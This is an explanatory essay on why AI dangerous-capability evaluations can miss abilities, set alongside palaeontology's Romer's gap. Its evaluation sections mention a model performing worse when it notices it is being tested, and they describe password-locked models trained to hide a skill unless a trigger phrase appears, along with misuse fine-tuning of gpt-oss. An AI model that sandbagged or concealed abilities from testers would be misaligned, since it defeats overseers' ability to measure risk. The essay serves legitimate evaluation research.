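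Scores on the two software benchmarks barely changed, but their usual budgets were already large, and the researchers less than doubled them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the same two benchmarks improved by about 25 percent when the budget was raised from a lower starting point, 1 million tokens, to 10 million. So the size of the shortfall depends on how large the tester's budget already was.

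HealthBench is a better counterexample, because scores hardly changed when the researchers gave the models more than 600 times the usual token budget. All six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when the agent gets weak feedback or none. McFadyen and colleagues do not call the plateau a limit of the models, because the scoring or the software around the models could also have held the scores down.

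On the cybersecurity exercises, by contrast, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the performance of seven models also rose with the budget, without a plateau, on two longer simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. When a model is still improving at the largest budget tested, its score is a lower bound on what it can do.

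A fixed cap on tokens affects long tasks most. Across 78 cybersecurity exercises and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, though individual tasks vary widely. A small budget therefore allows a full attempt at short tasks but not at long ones. One of the simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

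### Why newer models lose more to a small budget

AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that it can complete 80 percent of the time. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most advanced models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Older models gained less, so the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. A tester who kept the small budget would therefore also have underestimated how fast models were improving.

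McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving. They traced the progress between generations mainly to models solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. Savings in tokens were smaller and less consistent. They concluded that fixed-budget tests can increasingly understate what the best models can do.

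That doesn't hold for every model and task. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite. A model can also become so strong that a small token budget is enough. In a separate analysis, AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cybersecurity exercises with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest of those tasks would take a person 12 hours.

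A model can also be too weak for a larger budget to help. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance levelled off within the tested range, apparently because it couldn't do the later steps. A small budget therefore hides the most capability when a model is close to being able to do the task. Developers also most need the right result in that case, since a small-budget test will usually be accurate for a model far below or far above a danger threshold.

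### More attempts

A tester can let a model try again within the same run or start a new one. Within the same run, the model keeps what it has learned but may also keep a mistaken idea, while a new run drops both.

In McFadyen and colleagues' study, resubmission improved results on all five main benchmarks. The largest gain came on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it didn't.

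Whether that feedback is realistic depends on the danger. Someone breaking into a computer quickly finds out whether an attempt has worked, but someone following advice on a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks. The scoring raises the same issue, because the researchers counted a run as a success if *any* of its answers was correct, even when the model later replaced that answer with a worse one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. Counting any correct answer makes sense for an attacker who can test each one, but it overstates the help available to someone who can't.

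The researchers also recorded how each run ended, which indicates whether the token budget caused the failures. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92 percent of the unsolved runs stopped because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer, so more tokens alone would probably not have solved many of them. On Terminal-Bench, more than a third of the unsolved runs ran out of tokens, so the cap plausibly explains those failures. However, another AI model judged when answers had become repetitive, and it may have stopped some runs too soon.

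The last column of the table compares one long run with ten short, fresh runs that share the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped a great deal on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where a model can reach an answer quickly. It helped much less on the other three, where a model needs many steps to make progress.

Newer models gained less on every benchmark from splitting a long run into short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did better with one long run than with ten short ones. A tester who learned on older models to use many short runs could now miss abilities that appear only in a long run.

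### Tools, surrounding software and prompts

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which testers call a scaffold, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and selects the model's next input. Some scaffolds only repeat these steps. Others also make the model write a plan first, or have one copy of the model check another's work.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose tasks involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold. At the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

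Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At the harder level, Anthropic's strongest model depended on it most.

The 28-point difference leaves out runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. At the easier level, leaving them out instead shrinks the same model's difference from 13 points to 3. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Starace ran every model with its extended reasoning switched off, which few testers looking for a dangerous ability would do. Because the difference is the highest of three noisy scores minus the lowest, it can't be negative, so three equally good scaffolds would still show a small one.

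METR (2026) found almost no difference in results between its own general-purpose scaffolds and the commercial ones that developers had built for their models. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5 percent. METR then gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the model's estimated time horizon barely changed.

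Developers build these products for users who check in on the work. METR's tasks had no such user, but GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help. METR also rescored some correct answers that its scoring program had rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

The two sets of results are compatible. A poor scaffold can lower a capable model's score by many points, as the public agent programs did in METR's 2024 tests, while a tester who already has a decent scaffold may gain little from switching to another. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62 percent with heavy elicitation. A reader of a null result therefore needs to know whether the tester's scaffold was decent. A good score by a similar model with the same scaffold would help to show that it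 was.

Few of these studies isolate the effect of prompt wording. METR's gain of 8 points in 2024 came from prompts, tools and extra sampling together. In the 2026 comparison, Claude Code and Codex had much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list, and did no better. The list may even have made results worse. In one run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of a four-step plan before identifying its solution as poor, then submitted it anyway. METR thinks telling agents not to give up early might improve their results moderately.

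A tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that suit only those tasks. Under the guidelines in METR (2024), testers therefore make their adjustments on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. The aim is to estimate what people could plausibly get from the model with some further work, which may be more than it can do as released.

### Further training

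Further training changes the model itself. The trainer shows it examples of good work, or lets it attempt tasks and rewards the successes, and adjusts its internal numerical values to make success more likely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* gave an early estimate that some improvements made after the main training are worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1 percent of the cost. The estimate also covers methods other than further training.

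This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. A test of the released version can't show what the model could do after someone changes it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that standard tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that developers should have to test a version trained for misuse before releasing a model.

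OpenAI carried out such a test in 2025 before it released gpt-oss. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars of computing, who could extend the model's training but not build a similar model from scratch.

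The training changed the biology results a great deal. The released model scored zero on one set of long questions because it refused to answer them, while the trained model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 percent. The improvement across the biology tests came partly from removing refusals and partly from greater skill.

After the same training, the model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had built training examples for exactly that weakness. Having many copies of the model answer a question and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

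In cybersecurity the model hardly improved. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a web browser. Its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts and choosing the best of several commands, added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

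The reasons for the failures make this null result more convincing. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and dropping promising approaches too early, and the model had already been trained extensively in that kind of work. Refusals weren't the cause, because the original model had never refused these tasks. The browser made little difference, since the model didn't try to use it in 74 percent of cases and got useful information from it in only 4 percent.

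A better scaffold might relieve some of those weaknesses, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple. They also list as limitations their small training sets and the lack of any examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Every model they tested, including OpenAI's stronger o3, scored zero on five simulated networks unless it received hints. The researchers expected that a security professional could solve all five, but they had no human results to confirm it. The zeros are therefore less informative than the scores on the professional challenges, some of which the models solved.

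### An outside review and what came next

METR (2025) checked the methods of the gpt-oss study for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, including all four that METR considered urgent for drawing out the model's abilities, such as training it on biology tasks closer to the ones in the test. OpenAI adopted only two of the six proposals for additional tests or checks on existing tests.

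OpenAI limited the review to changes that its staff could make within 14 working days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI wouldn't disclose the scores at which it would have classed the model as highly capable, though OpenAI said it had set these thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI searched hard, but they can't tell what result would have led it to conclude that the model was highly capable.

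The version of the study presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (Wallace et al., 2026) reaches much the same conclusion, that the new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited. That conclusion covers only one model, but the 2025 version also reported that every model the team had evaluated was meaningfully below OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further evaluations had placed a new model, Astra, at the "Critical" threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

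Models also improved quickly in biology. In April 2026, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. These versions scored higher than all its human experts on its written tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge, but its tests of longer practical tasks were less conclusive.

Astra and GPT-5.5 are much stronger models than gpt-oss, so none of this shows that the 2025 study missed something in that model. But a reader who had taken the study to mean that AI couldn't do these things would have been wrong within about a year.

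### Old models and missing details

Academic papers are often open to that misreading. *Frontier Lag* identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of them, it could compare the tested model with the best one available at the time, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag is growing by about 4 points a year.

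The size of the lag is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4 percent of the papers with full text available gave the date of their tests, so the audit had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median lag was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful in other ways too, or the estimated dates may have inflated the overall lag.

Missing details make it hard for readers to correct for the lag. Only 21.2 percent of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode stated in their full text whether the mode was on. Yet the audit estimates that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Small handicaps can also accumulate. If nine choices each preserved 90 percent of a model's performance, the model would show only 39 percent of it. The audit presents this as an illustration, because in practice a strength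 in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

The audit has two limits as evidence about null results. First, it didn't repeat any of the tests, so it doesn't show how many of the reported failures would have been successes with a newer model. Second, developers who test a model before release are testing the right model, almost by definition. They may still use too small a budget or a poor scaffold, but the audit's main finding isn't evidence that they do.

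### Which null results are thin searches

The claim that many capability evaluations are poor searches is well supported for long tasks that testers ran on small token budgets. The Last Ones is the clearest example. No model has completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a failure at 2.5 million has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Before 2012, fossil collectors had similarly made brief visits to Tournaisian sites that needed years of work.

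Null results caused by refusals belong in the same group, as the zero in biology showed. So do conclusions about AI in general drawn from one old model with unreported settings. The reader may be more at fault for such conclusions than the tester, who may have reported accurately on that one model.

The cybersecurity tests of gpt-oss are closer to a thorough excavation. The researchers gave the model extra training, better tools and many more attempts, methods that would be unlikely to fail for the same reason. The result is good evidence that the model, as it stood in 2025, couldn't reliably do professional cybersecurity work, but much weaker evidence that nobody could get it to succeed occasionally.

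METR also used more than benchmark scores when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that further development along existing trends would pose low risk for the threats it studied. It examined the model's written reasoning and used information from OpenAI about how it had trained the model and elicited its abilities. The assessment therefore depends partly on trusting OpenAI.

HealthBench falls somewhere between the two. Its score stayed flat while the budget grew 600-fold, which is strong evidence that the budget wasn't limiting the score. But every run used the same kind of scaffold and the same automatic grader, and a fault in either would also have kept the score flat. A larger budget also wouldn't reveal the ability of a model that performs worse when it notices it is being tested.

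## How to tell a real absence from a failed search

A tester can look for faults like these with a positive control, which means running the same search on something they know is there. If the search misses it, its other null results mean little. Palaeontologists can't plant a skeleton for collectors to find, but they can check whether a bed holds other animals that should have fossilised in the same way.

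### Other animals as a control

*Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* uses the term "taphonomic control group" for animals that often turn up in the same rocks as the group researchers are looking for, or at least in rocks from the same environments. For example, the oldest fossils of *Clypeaster*, a genus of sea biscuits related to the sand dollars, come from Middle Eocene rocks around the Mediterranean and the Middle East. Older rocks in the region hold similar sea urchins but no *Clypeaster*, so the genus probably arose no earlier than the start of the Eocene, about 56 million years ago.

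The inference is limited because two groups never occur together in every bed, and one may be missing from a bed by chance. The control also has to come from the region where the missing group arose. Collectors know the sand dollar *Mellita* well from the Atlantic coast of the United States, but the oldest members of its wider group come only from Uruguay, Argentina and Chile, where few people have searched for *Mellita*. Older U.S. rocks with other sea urchins but no *Mellita* might show only that it had not yet arrived there.

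*Can We Reliably Calibrate Deep Nodes in the Tetrapod Tree?* gives four conditions for treating an absence as real. The missing animals must fossilise at least as easily as the animals found. The known sites must sample both the habitats and the parts of the world where the missing animals lived. Collectors must also have done enough work to find them, which takes longer if they were rare.

The same paper shows how an absence can mislead when a condition fails. One compilation of dates gave the group containing all modern amphibians a maximum age of 272.8 million years, because later Permian rocks in Russia, China and South Africa had produced no definite early members. But some researchers place *Gerobatrachus*, a Texas fossil that is probably about 276 million years old, on the line leading to frogs and salamanders. If they are right, the early members were missing from those collections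 because they lived elsewhere.

Researchers use a stricter version of the control on single fossils. *Bias and Sensitivity in the Placement of Fossil Taxa* describes *Myllokunmingia*, an early vertebrate whose fossils show gill cartilages but no cartilage skull. Gill cartilages usually rot away sooner than a skull, so the animal probably never had a cartilage skull. The fossil lamprey *Mayomyzon* also lacks some features of living lampreys, but those features all decay early, so their absence is weak evidence that the living animal lacked them. A good control is therefore something that would be at least as hard to detect as the missing thing if both were present.

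### The fish bed at Foulden

Foulden, a village a few miles from Berwick-upon-Tweed, has a Tournaisian bed full of fossil fish. A local teenager, T. M. Ovens, collected almost 150 fossils there between 1910 and 1912. *Foulden, Borders* (Jarzembowski, Siveter and colleagues, 2010) describes a much more careful excavation in 1980 and 1981. The excavators marked a large slab with a grid, moved it to a laboratory and took it apart layer by layer, recording each fossil's position and orientation. The main bed, only 39 centimetres thick, contained ray-finned fish, large lobe-finned fish, crustaceans and a layer crowded with small spiny fish that may have died together.

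The bed has produced no tetrapods. This was a strong null result by the standards of the time, because the bed preserved small and large vertebrates and the excavators searched it thoroughly. Stan Wood, who helped pay for the work, later helped find the tetrapods at Burnmouth and Willie's Hole, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the absence.

If collectors identify 300 fish and no tetrapods in such a bed, the rule of three implies that tetrapods probably made up no more than about 1 percent of the vertebrates buried there, provided that both fossilise equally well. That limit applies only to the one deposit, and a few tetrapods could still have lived in the lake.

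Tetrapods certainly lived near Foulden. Collectors found "Ribbo" and several others at Willie's Hole, 5 kilometres to the west. Jarzembowski and colleagues mention Willie's Hole in their 2010 account, but only in connection with a crustacean.

The two sites may not be the same age. Jarzembowski and colleagues use spores to date the Foulden bed to the late Tournaisian, about 348 million years ago, but place it only about 100 metres above the base of the local rocks. Marshall and colleagues place Willie's Hole between 100 and 200 metres above the base, in the lower part of the same formation. Foulden could therefore be close to Willie's Hole in age or several million years younger. Either way, Burnmouth, about 7 kilometres from Foulden, has tetrapods at levels from 35 to 383 metres above the base, a range that covers much of the Tournaisian.

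Habitat probably explains the difference better than age. Foulden was a lake, perhaps a slightly salty one, and most of its fossils are of animals that swam. One of the richest layers at Burnmouth formed when floods swept mud and remains across a floodplain where plants grew. *A Fish and Tetrapod Fauna from Romer's Gap* describes how the team cut out a block a metre square and 30 centimetres deep. That block and the same metre of rock close by contained several kinds of lungfish, two kinds of large predatory fish called rhizodonts, and at least four kinds of tetrapod. So Tournaisian rocks that preserve fish can also preserve tetrapods, as long as the tetrapods died where sediment could bury them.

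As far as anyone knows, tetrapods were rare in the lake at Foulden. But it would have been wrong to conclude from that site that they were missing from the Scottish Borders, because their fossils have been found 5 kilometres away.

A count of fish fossils can also include misidentified tetrapods. *Pederpes*, found in 1971, was at first taken for a fish, and researchers only later recognised it as a tetrapod. A jaw from Northern Ireland, now called *Occidens*, was kept in a collection under the name of a fish for well over a century.

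Palaeontologists face the Foulden question again in Asia and the southern continents. *Can We Reliably Calibrate Deep Nodes in the Tetrapod Tree?* reports that some Carboniferous and early Permian rocks there have yielded ray-finned fish, sharks and lungfish but almost no tetrapods. It recommends more collecting rather than treating the absence as real, which seems right because so few people have looked there.

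### When a second gap adds little

Researchers often look for a second record that shows the same gap. Ward's low-oxygen hypothesis relied partly on a gap in land arthropods that matched the gap in tetrapods. Sallan and Coates (2010), in *End-Devonian extinction and a bottleneck in the early evolution*, instead used the lack of Tournaisian insects and other land animals to support their view that Romer's gap was a long slump after a mass extinction.

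A Tournaisian land arthropod was already known, a scorpion from Foulden about 25 centimetres long, named in 1986. It belonged to a group that was among the first to adapt to land. One scorpion could not show that land arthropods were common, but it came from a site excavated with unusual care, as we would expect if the arthropod gap came largely from a lack of searching. The arthropods that Smithson and colleagues reported in 2012 fit the same pattern.

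The fish at Foulden were a useful control because any tetrapods there would have been buried in the same mud and searched for by the same collectors. The missing arthropods were poor support for a real absence because they, too, depended on the same conditions as the tetrapods. Finding one of two such groups shows that the conditions were good enough, but bad conditions would also produce a record with neither. Adding more missing groups doesn't strengthen the case, just as adding more clean trials doesn't help if they all share a faulty setup.

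A second record is stronger evidence if it could not have failed for the same reason as the first. Charcoal in Tournaisian rocks gave evidence about the oxygen level that did not depend on finding rare animals. A group of organisms with a different collecting history, or from different rocks, would also have been a better check than arthropods from the same neglected floodplains.

The arthropod gap has not closed completely either. For insects it lasts until about 325 million years ago, well after the end of Romer's gap, and scorpion fossils don't fill it. Insects may have been rare, or they may have fossilised badly. The tetrapod finds don't show which, because the two gaps could share a cause but don't have to.

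### Placoderms, an absence that has held

Sallan and Coates had a stronger case with placoderms, armoured fish that dominated Devonian waters. *New findings in a 400 million-year-old Devonian placoderm* describes them as the best-known and most diverse vertebrates of the period, with about 330 named kinds. They lived in every habitable body of water, and their large bony plates fossilised readily. Collectors find them up to the end of the Devonian but not afterwards. *A well-preserved 'placoderm' (stem-group Gnathostomata) upper jaw from the Early Devonian* still dates their last appearance to the end of the Devonian, 359 million years ago.

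The four conditions show why this absence is so much stronger than the old absence of tetrapods.

| Condition | Tournaisian tetrapods, before 2012 | Placoderms after the Devonian |
|---|---|---|
| They fossilise as easily as the animals found | Doubtful, since many were small | Yes, because of their armour |
| Known sites sample their habitat | Better for water than for land | Yes, they lived in all kinds of water |
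| Known sites sample their part of the world | Almost entirely Scotland and Nova Scotia | Yes, fish sites are widespread |
| Collectors have searched enough | No, only two productive sites | Yes, many sites are rich in other fish |

Sallan and Coates compared the animals at 66 well-sampled sites, dating from 391 to 318 million years ago. On their measure, 0 means that two sets of sites have very similar animals and 1 means that the animals are entirely different. Sites from the last stage of the Devonian and sites from the Tournaisian scored 0.76, and about 44 percent of the major groups in the analysis disappeared between the two. Arthrodires, a group of placoderms, had been the most diverse vertebrates in the world until then, so they didn't fade out gradually, as they might have if preservation had been declining.

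The same comparison led them to reject another apparent loss. Researchers had long placed one of the great mass extinctions about 15 million years earlier, at the start of the last Devonian stage. But vertebrate sites from before and after it scored only 0.09. Sallan and Coates suggest that vertebrates seemed to decline then because the data included only four marine sites from after the event, compared with nine from before.

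A later team, which included Coates himself, tested the end-Devonian result by adding the new finds from Burnmouth and Blue Beach to the data. *A Fish and Tetrapod Fauna from Romer's Gap* reports that the split between Devonian and Carboniferous animals remained, although it was weaker in fresh and brackish water than in the sea. The new fossils therefore weakened the case for a long slump in tetrapods but not the case for the extinction of the placoderms.

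Burnmouth provides a small test of whether the placoderms' absence is real. Searchers there found delicate tetrapod bones that generations of geologists had missed, but they listed no placoderms among the fish from their metre of rock. A thick armour plate should have been easier to spot than the jaw of *Aytonerpeton*, which only a scan revealed.

### Olson's gap, an absence still in dispute

Olson's gap is a shortage of tetrapod fossils from the middle Permian, about 272 to 265 million years ago. The known tetrapods from before the gap are mostly archaic forms and early amniotes, while those from after it are mostly therapsids, the group that later gave rise to mammals. Some palaeontologists have argued that the change reflects a real extinction, which they call Olson's Extinction.

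*Can We Reliably Calibrate Deep Nodes in the Tetrapod Tree?* treats the interval as badly sampled and says it isn't yet possible to tell whether the missing animals were really absent. One difficulty is that North American and European finds dominate the earlier record, and good records from South Africa, Brazil, Russia and China join them only in the later part of the middle Permian. A comparison of the animals before and after the gap is therefore partly a comparison of different regions.

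A real extinction could have happened during a poorly sampled interval, but the gap would make it look more sudden than it was. If collectors have few fossils from seven million years, many species will seem to vanish at the start of that interval, whether they died out together or one at a time.

### What choosing a filled gap does to the argument

These cases matter because Romer's gap is a convenient choice for anyone who wants to distrust null results. A writer looking for a gap that closed could find one whether one in ten closes or nine in ten, so a good example is almost no evidence of how often gaps close.

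Romer's gap also had an unusual advantage in that tetrapod fossils were known from both before and after it, so, as Romer saw, some tetrapods must have lived through it. Palaeontologists call a stretch without fossils a gap when they have fossils from both sides. They have no placoderm fossils from the last 359 million years, a far longer stretch, but nobody calls it "the placoderm gap" because there are no later fossils to end it. A survey of named gaps would therefore leave it out.

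To estimate how often such absences are overturned, a researcher would need a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. The list might include every important absence that palaeontologists had noted by 1950, whether or not it had a name. The researcher would then count how many had been filled, how many had held and how many were still in dispute, and record how much searching each had received. The finds from Scotland and Nova Scotia concern a single case, so they can't supply this rate.

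Such a count would have to allow for finds that are later redated to outside the gap. In 2004 researchers dated the jaw of *Occidens* to the Tournaisian, which made it only the second tetrapod recognised from Romer's gap. Marshall and colleagues extracted spores from the rock attached to the jaw and showed that it dates from the late Viséan, after the gap. Removing it would have halved the list in 2004, but it makes little difference now because enough other fossils have been found.

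Romer's gap can still show how a thin search misled experts, but not that the next null result is probably wrong. The same selection affects stories about AI, because people remember a model that turned out to have an ability its testers had missed, and they have less reason to write about a model that failed a test in 2024 and still fails it.

### Controls for a capability test

In AI testing, the most direct positive control is another model that has the ability. If it succeeds with the same tools, prompts and budget, the test can detect the ability in at least one model. The ability must be no easier to detect in the control than in the model under test, just as gill cartilages were a better check on a missing skull than tougher parts would have been. A very strong model may capture a flag in twenty commands where a weaker but still capable one needs two hundred, so the strong model's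 success would not show that a limit of fifty commands was enough.

This control isn't available when the tester is looking for something no model has yet done, because there is no earlier model with the ability to check the test on. Testers then need substitutes, which all check less.

A human baseline is a score from people who attempt the same tasks. If a skilled person succeeds, the task is possible, the instructions are clear enough and the scorer can recognise a right answer. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers had no human baseline for the five simulated networks, so an impossible step could also have produced a zero.

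Unlike a model, a person can notice a frozen screen, ask what an ambiguous sentence means, or remember yesterday's work without notes. A person's success therefore doesn't show that the model's commands reached the machine, that the model attempted the task, or that it had enough tokens. For a fair comparison, the person should work through the same text interface as the model, with the same files and tools, though even this won't show whether the model refused.

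A tester can start with an easier version of a task, such as a practice network with one security barrier, and add barriers until the model fails. Success on the first version shows that the software works and that the model will attempt this kind of task. The hints in the gpt-oss study provided a similar check, because the models' progress with them ruled out a complete breakdown of the setup.

An easy version of a task is a weak control for anything that grows with the task's length, such as the number of tokens a model needs. To check whether the token cap is too low, the tester needs a control about as long as the attack, such as a harmless software task that uses the same tools. If the model completes the control within the cap but still fails the attack, the cap is less likely to be the cause.

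The harmless task does for the tester what fish did for the excavators at Foulden, but only if it shares the dangerous task's setup. Several null results need different setups to reinforce one another. Suppose a developer runs five cybersecurity benchmarks with the same scaffold, token limit and prompt style, and the model fails the hard tasks in all five. If the scaffold cuts off the end of long command outputs, that defect could explain every failure, just as one cause could explain both the missing tetrapods and the missing arthropods. A report that lists the five benchmarks as separate findings would then overstate the evidence.

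After five benchmarks in one setup find no dangerous capability, having another team rerun one of them with its own scaffold and a larger budget would add more evidence than running a sixth in the same setup. A capable model might succeed in the new setup where the first would have blocked it. The two teams can still miss the same capability, for instance if both use the same published prompts.

### Planting a skill to see whether testers can find it

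AI researchers have a control that palaeontologists lack, because they can hide a known ability in a model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to do this with a password. The researchers trained a model to give strong answers when the password appeared before and after a problem, and weak answers to the same problems without it. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

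The model also had to learn not to respond to just any odd sentence, so 80 percent of the training prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about catching a swordfish, and the other 20 percent contained none. The choice of password made very little difference to how well the lock worked or to how well the model did after researchers tried to remove the lock.

The password lets researchers confirm that the ability is still there. They can then try to elicit it without the password and compare the result with the model's unlocked score. In these experiments, further training on a few good worked examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability in full. Rewarding the model for correct answers, without any good examples, also often worked, but less reliably. This matters for dangerous abilities that go beyond what human experts can demonstrate, because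 nobody could write the examples.

Such experiments can estimate the detection probability, which for most capability tests is a matter of opinion. Suppose a method recovers the hidden skill in all of 20 locked models. The reasoning behind the rule of three, applied to misses, gives a 95 percent lower bound of about 86 percent on its detection probability. A null result from that method would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 0.14. With only five models and five successes, the lower bound is 55 percent and the ratio could be as high as 0.45, so a control needs enough trials to support much confidence in a null result.

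These figures apply only if the locked models resemble the model under test, which critics can reasonably doubt. A planted skill may be easier to recover than one a model picked up by itself. The locked model was trained to produce complete, strong answers, which were then tied to a phrase, so a little more training may only have to remove the lock. A skill that a model picked up by itself may exist in pieces it has never put together, and a few examples might not be enough to assemble them.

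A planted skill may also be too *hard* to recover. The researchers trained the locked model to answer badly, even when someone tried unusual prompts. An ordinary model that fails a test may have had no such training and might need only a better tool or more time. So a prompting method could fail on the locked model and still work well on the ordinary one.

The size of this problem depends on how much the method's detection rates differ between planted and natural skills. If it finds 90 percent of both, a null result lowers a 50 percent belief that the model has the ability to about 9 percent. If it finds 90 percent of planted skills but only half of natural ones, the belief falls only to 33 percent. A tester can't determine which case applies from the planted-skill experiment alone.

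A control can be useful without matching its target exactly. If a method can't recover a skill hidden behind a simple password, researchers shouldn't have much trust in it to find one that is hidden more thoroughly. They can also hide skills in several ways, some shallow and some deep, and see whether the method's success rate stays high. If it does, how a skill is hidden probably matters less. If the rate drops sharply for one way of hiding skills, they have learned which kind of hidden ability the method would miss.

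Testers can also check a search method against natural abilities that were discovered late. AISI's models solved some cybersecurity tasks only with a large token budget. Because those models are now known to have the ability, a tester can try a method that uses less compute on them and count how many of the known successes it finds. Nobody planted these skills, which answers the main objection to the password experiments. But the sample includes only abilities that somebody eventually found, just as a list of filled fossil gaps includes only animals that somebody eventually dug up, so it will tend to overstate how well any method finds the rest.

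## Where the comparison breaks

AI testers can check a search method by planting a skill in a model, but palaeontologists can't run the same check on the Tournaisian fossil record. The two kinds of search differ in several other ways, some much more important than others. In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse developed a way to sort such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that she put the better-known case in one column of a table and the case in question in another, then compared them row by row.

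The rows fall into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates by comparing gas molecules with billiard balls. The positive analogy is the points of likeness, such as mass, which both have. The negative analogy is the points of difference, such as colour, which billiard balls have and molecules don't. The neutral analogy is the points nobody has settled yet, such as whether molecules scatter off one another as balls do.

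Neutral points can turn out to be similarities or differences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Bohr model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen. When physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the neutral points turned out to be differences.

| | Fossil search | Capability test | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor search can miss what is there | Yes | Yes | Likeness |
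| One clear find outweighs many failures | Yes | Yes | Likeness |
| Repeating a flawed search adds little | Yes | Yes | Likeness |
| Earlier and later examples prove that some existed in between | Yes | No | Difference |
| The thing sought can appear after the search | No | Yes | Difference |
| The thing sought can react to the search | No | Yes | Difference |
| Searchers can repeat the search under new conditions | Sometimes | Usually | Difference |
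| Its presence depends on how much effort people make | No | Yes | Difference |
| New kinds are rare and hard to recognise at first | Yes | Unsettled | Not yet known |

Paul Bartha's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, starts by asking what connects the premises to the conclusion in the better-known case. The comparison fails if the other case lacks something that this connection needs, so counting the rows wouldn't tell us whether the comparison holds. For Romer's gap, the connection is that a search with a low detection probability gives a weak null result. This follows from arithmetic, so none of the differences can break that connection. They can change the detection probability, the tester's starting odds, or the claim that the null result is about.

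A difference between two cases can also strengthen an argument that compares them. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica. But warmth favours life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars than for Mars today. Similarly, some differences between fossils and AI models make a null result more trustworthy for models than for fossils.

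### Lines of descent without fossils

Romer saw that some tetrapods must have lived through the gap, because later tetrapods descended from earlier ones. Palaeontologists use the term "ghost lineage" for a line that must have existed but has left no known fossils. Coelacanths, a group of fish related to lungfish and tetrapods, have a ghost lineage of about 80 million years. It runs from their last known fossils to the coelacanths now living in deep water near volcanic islands.

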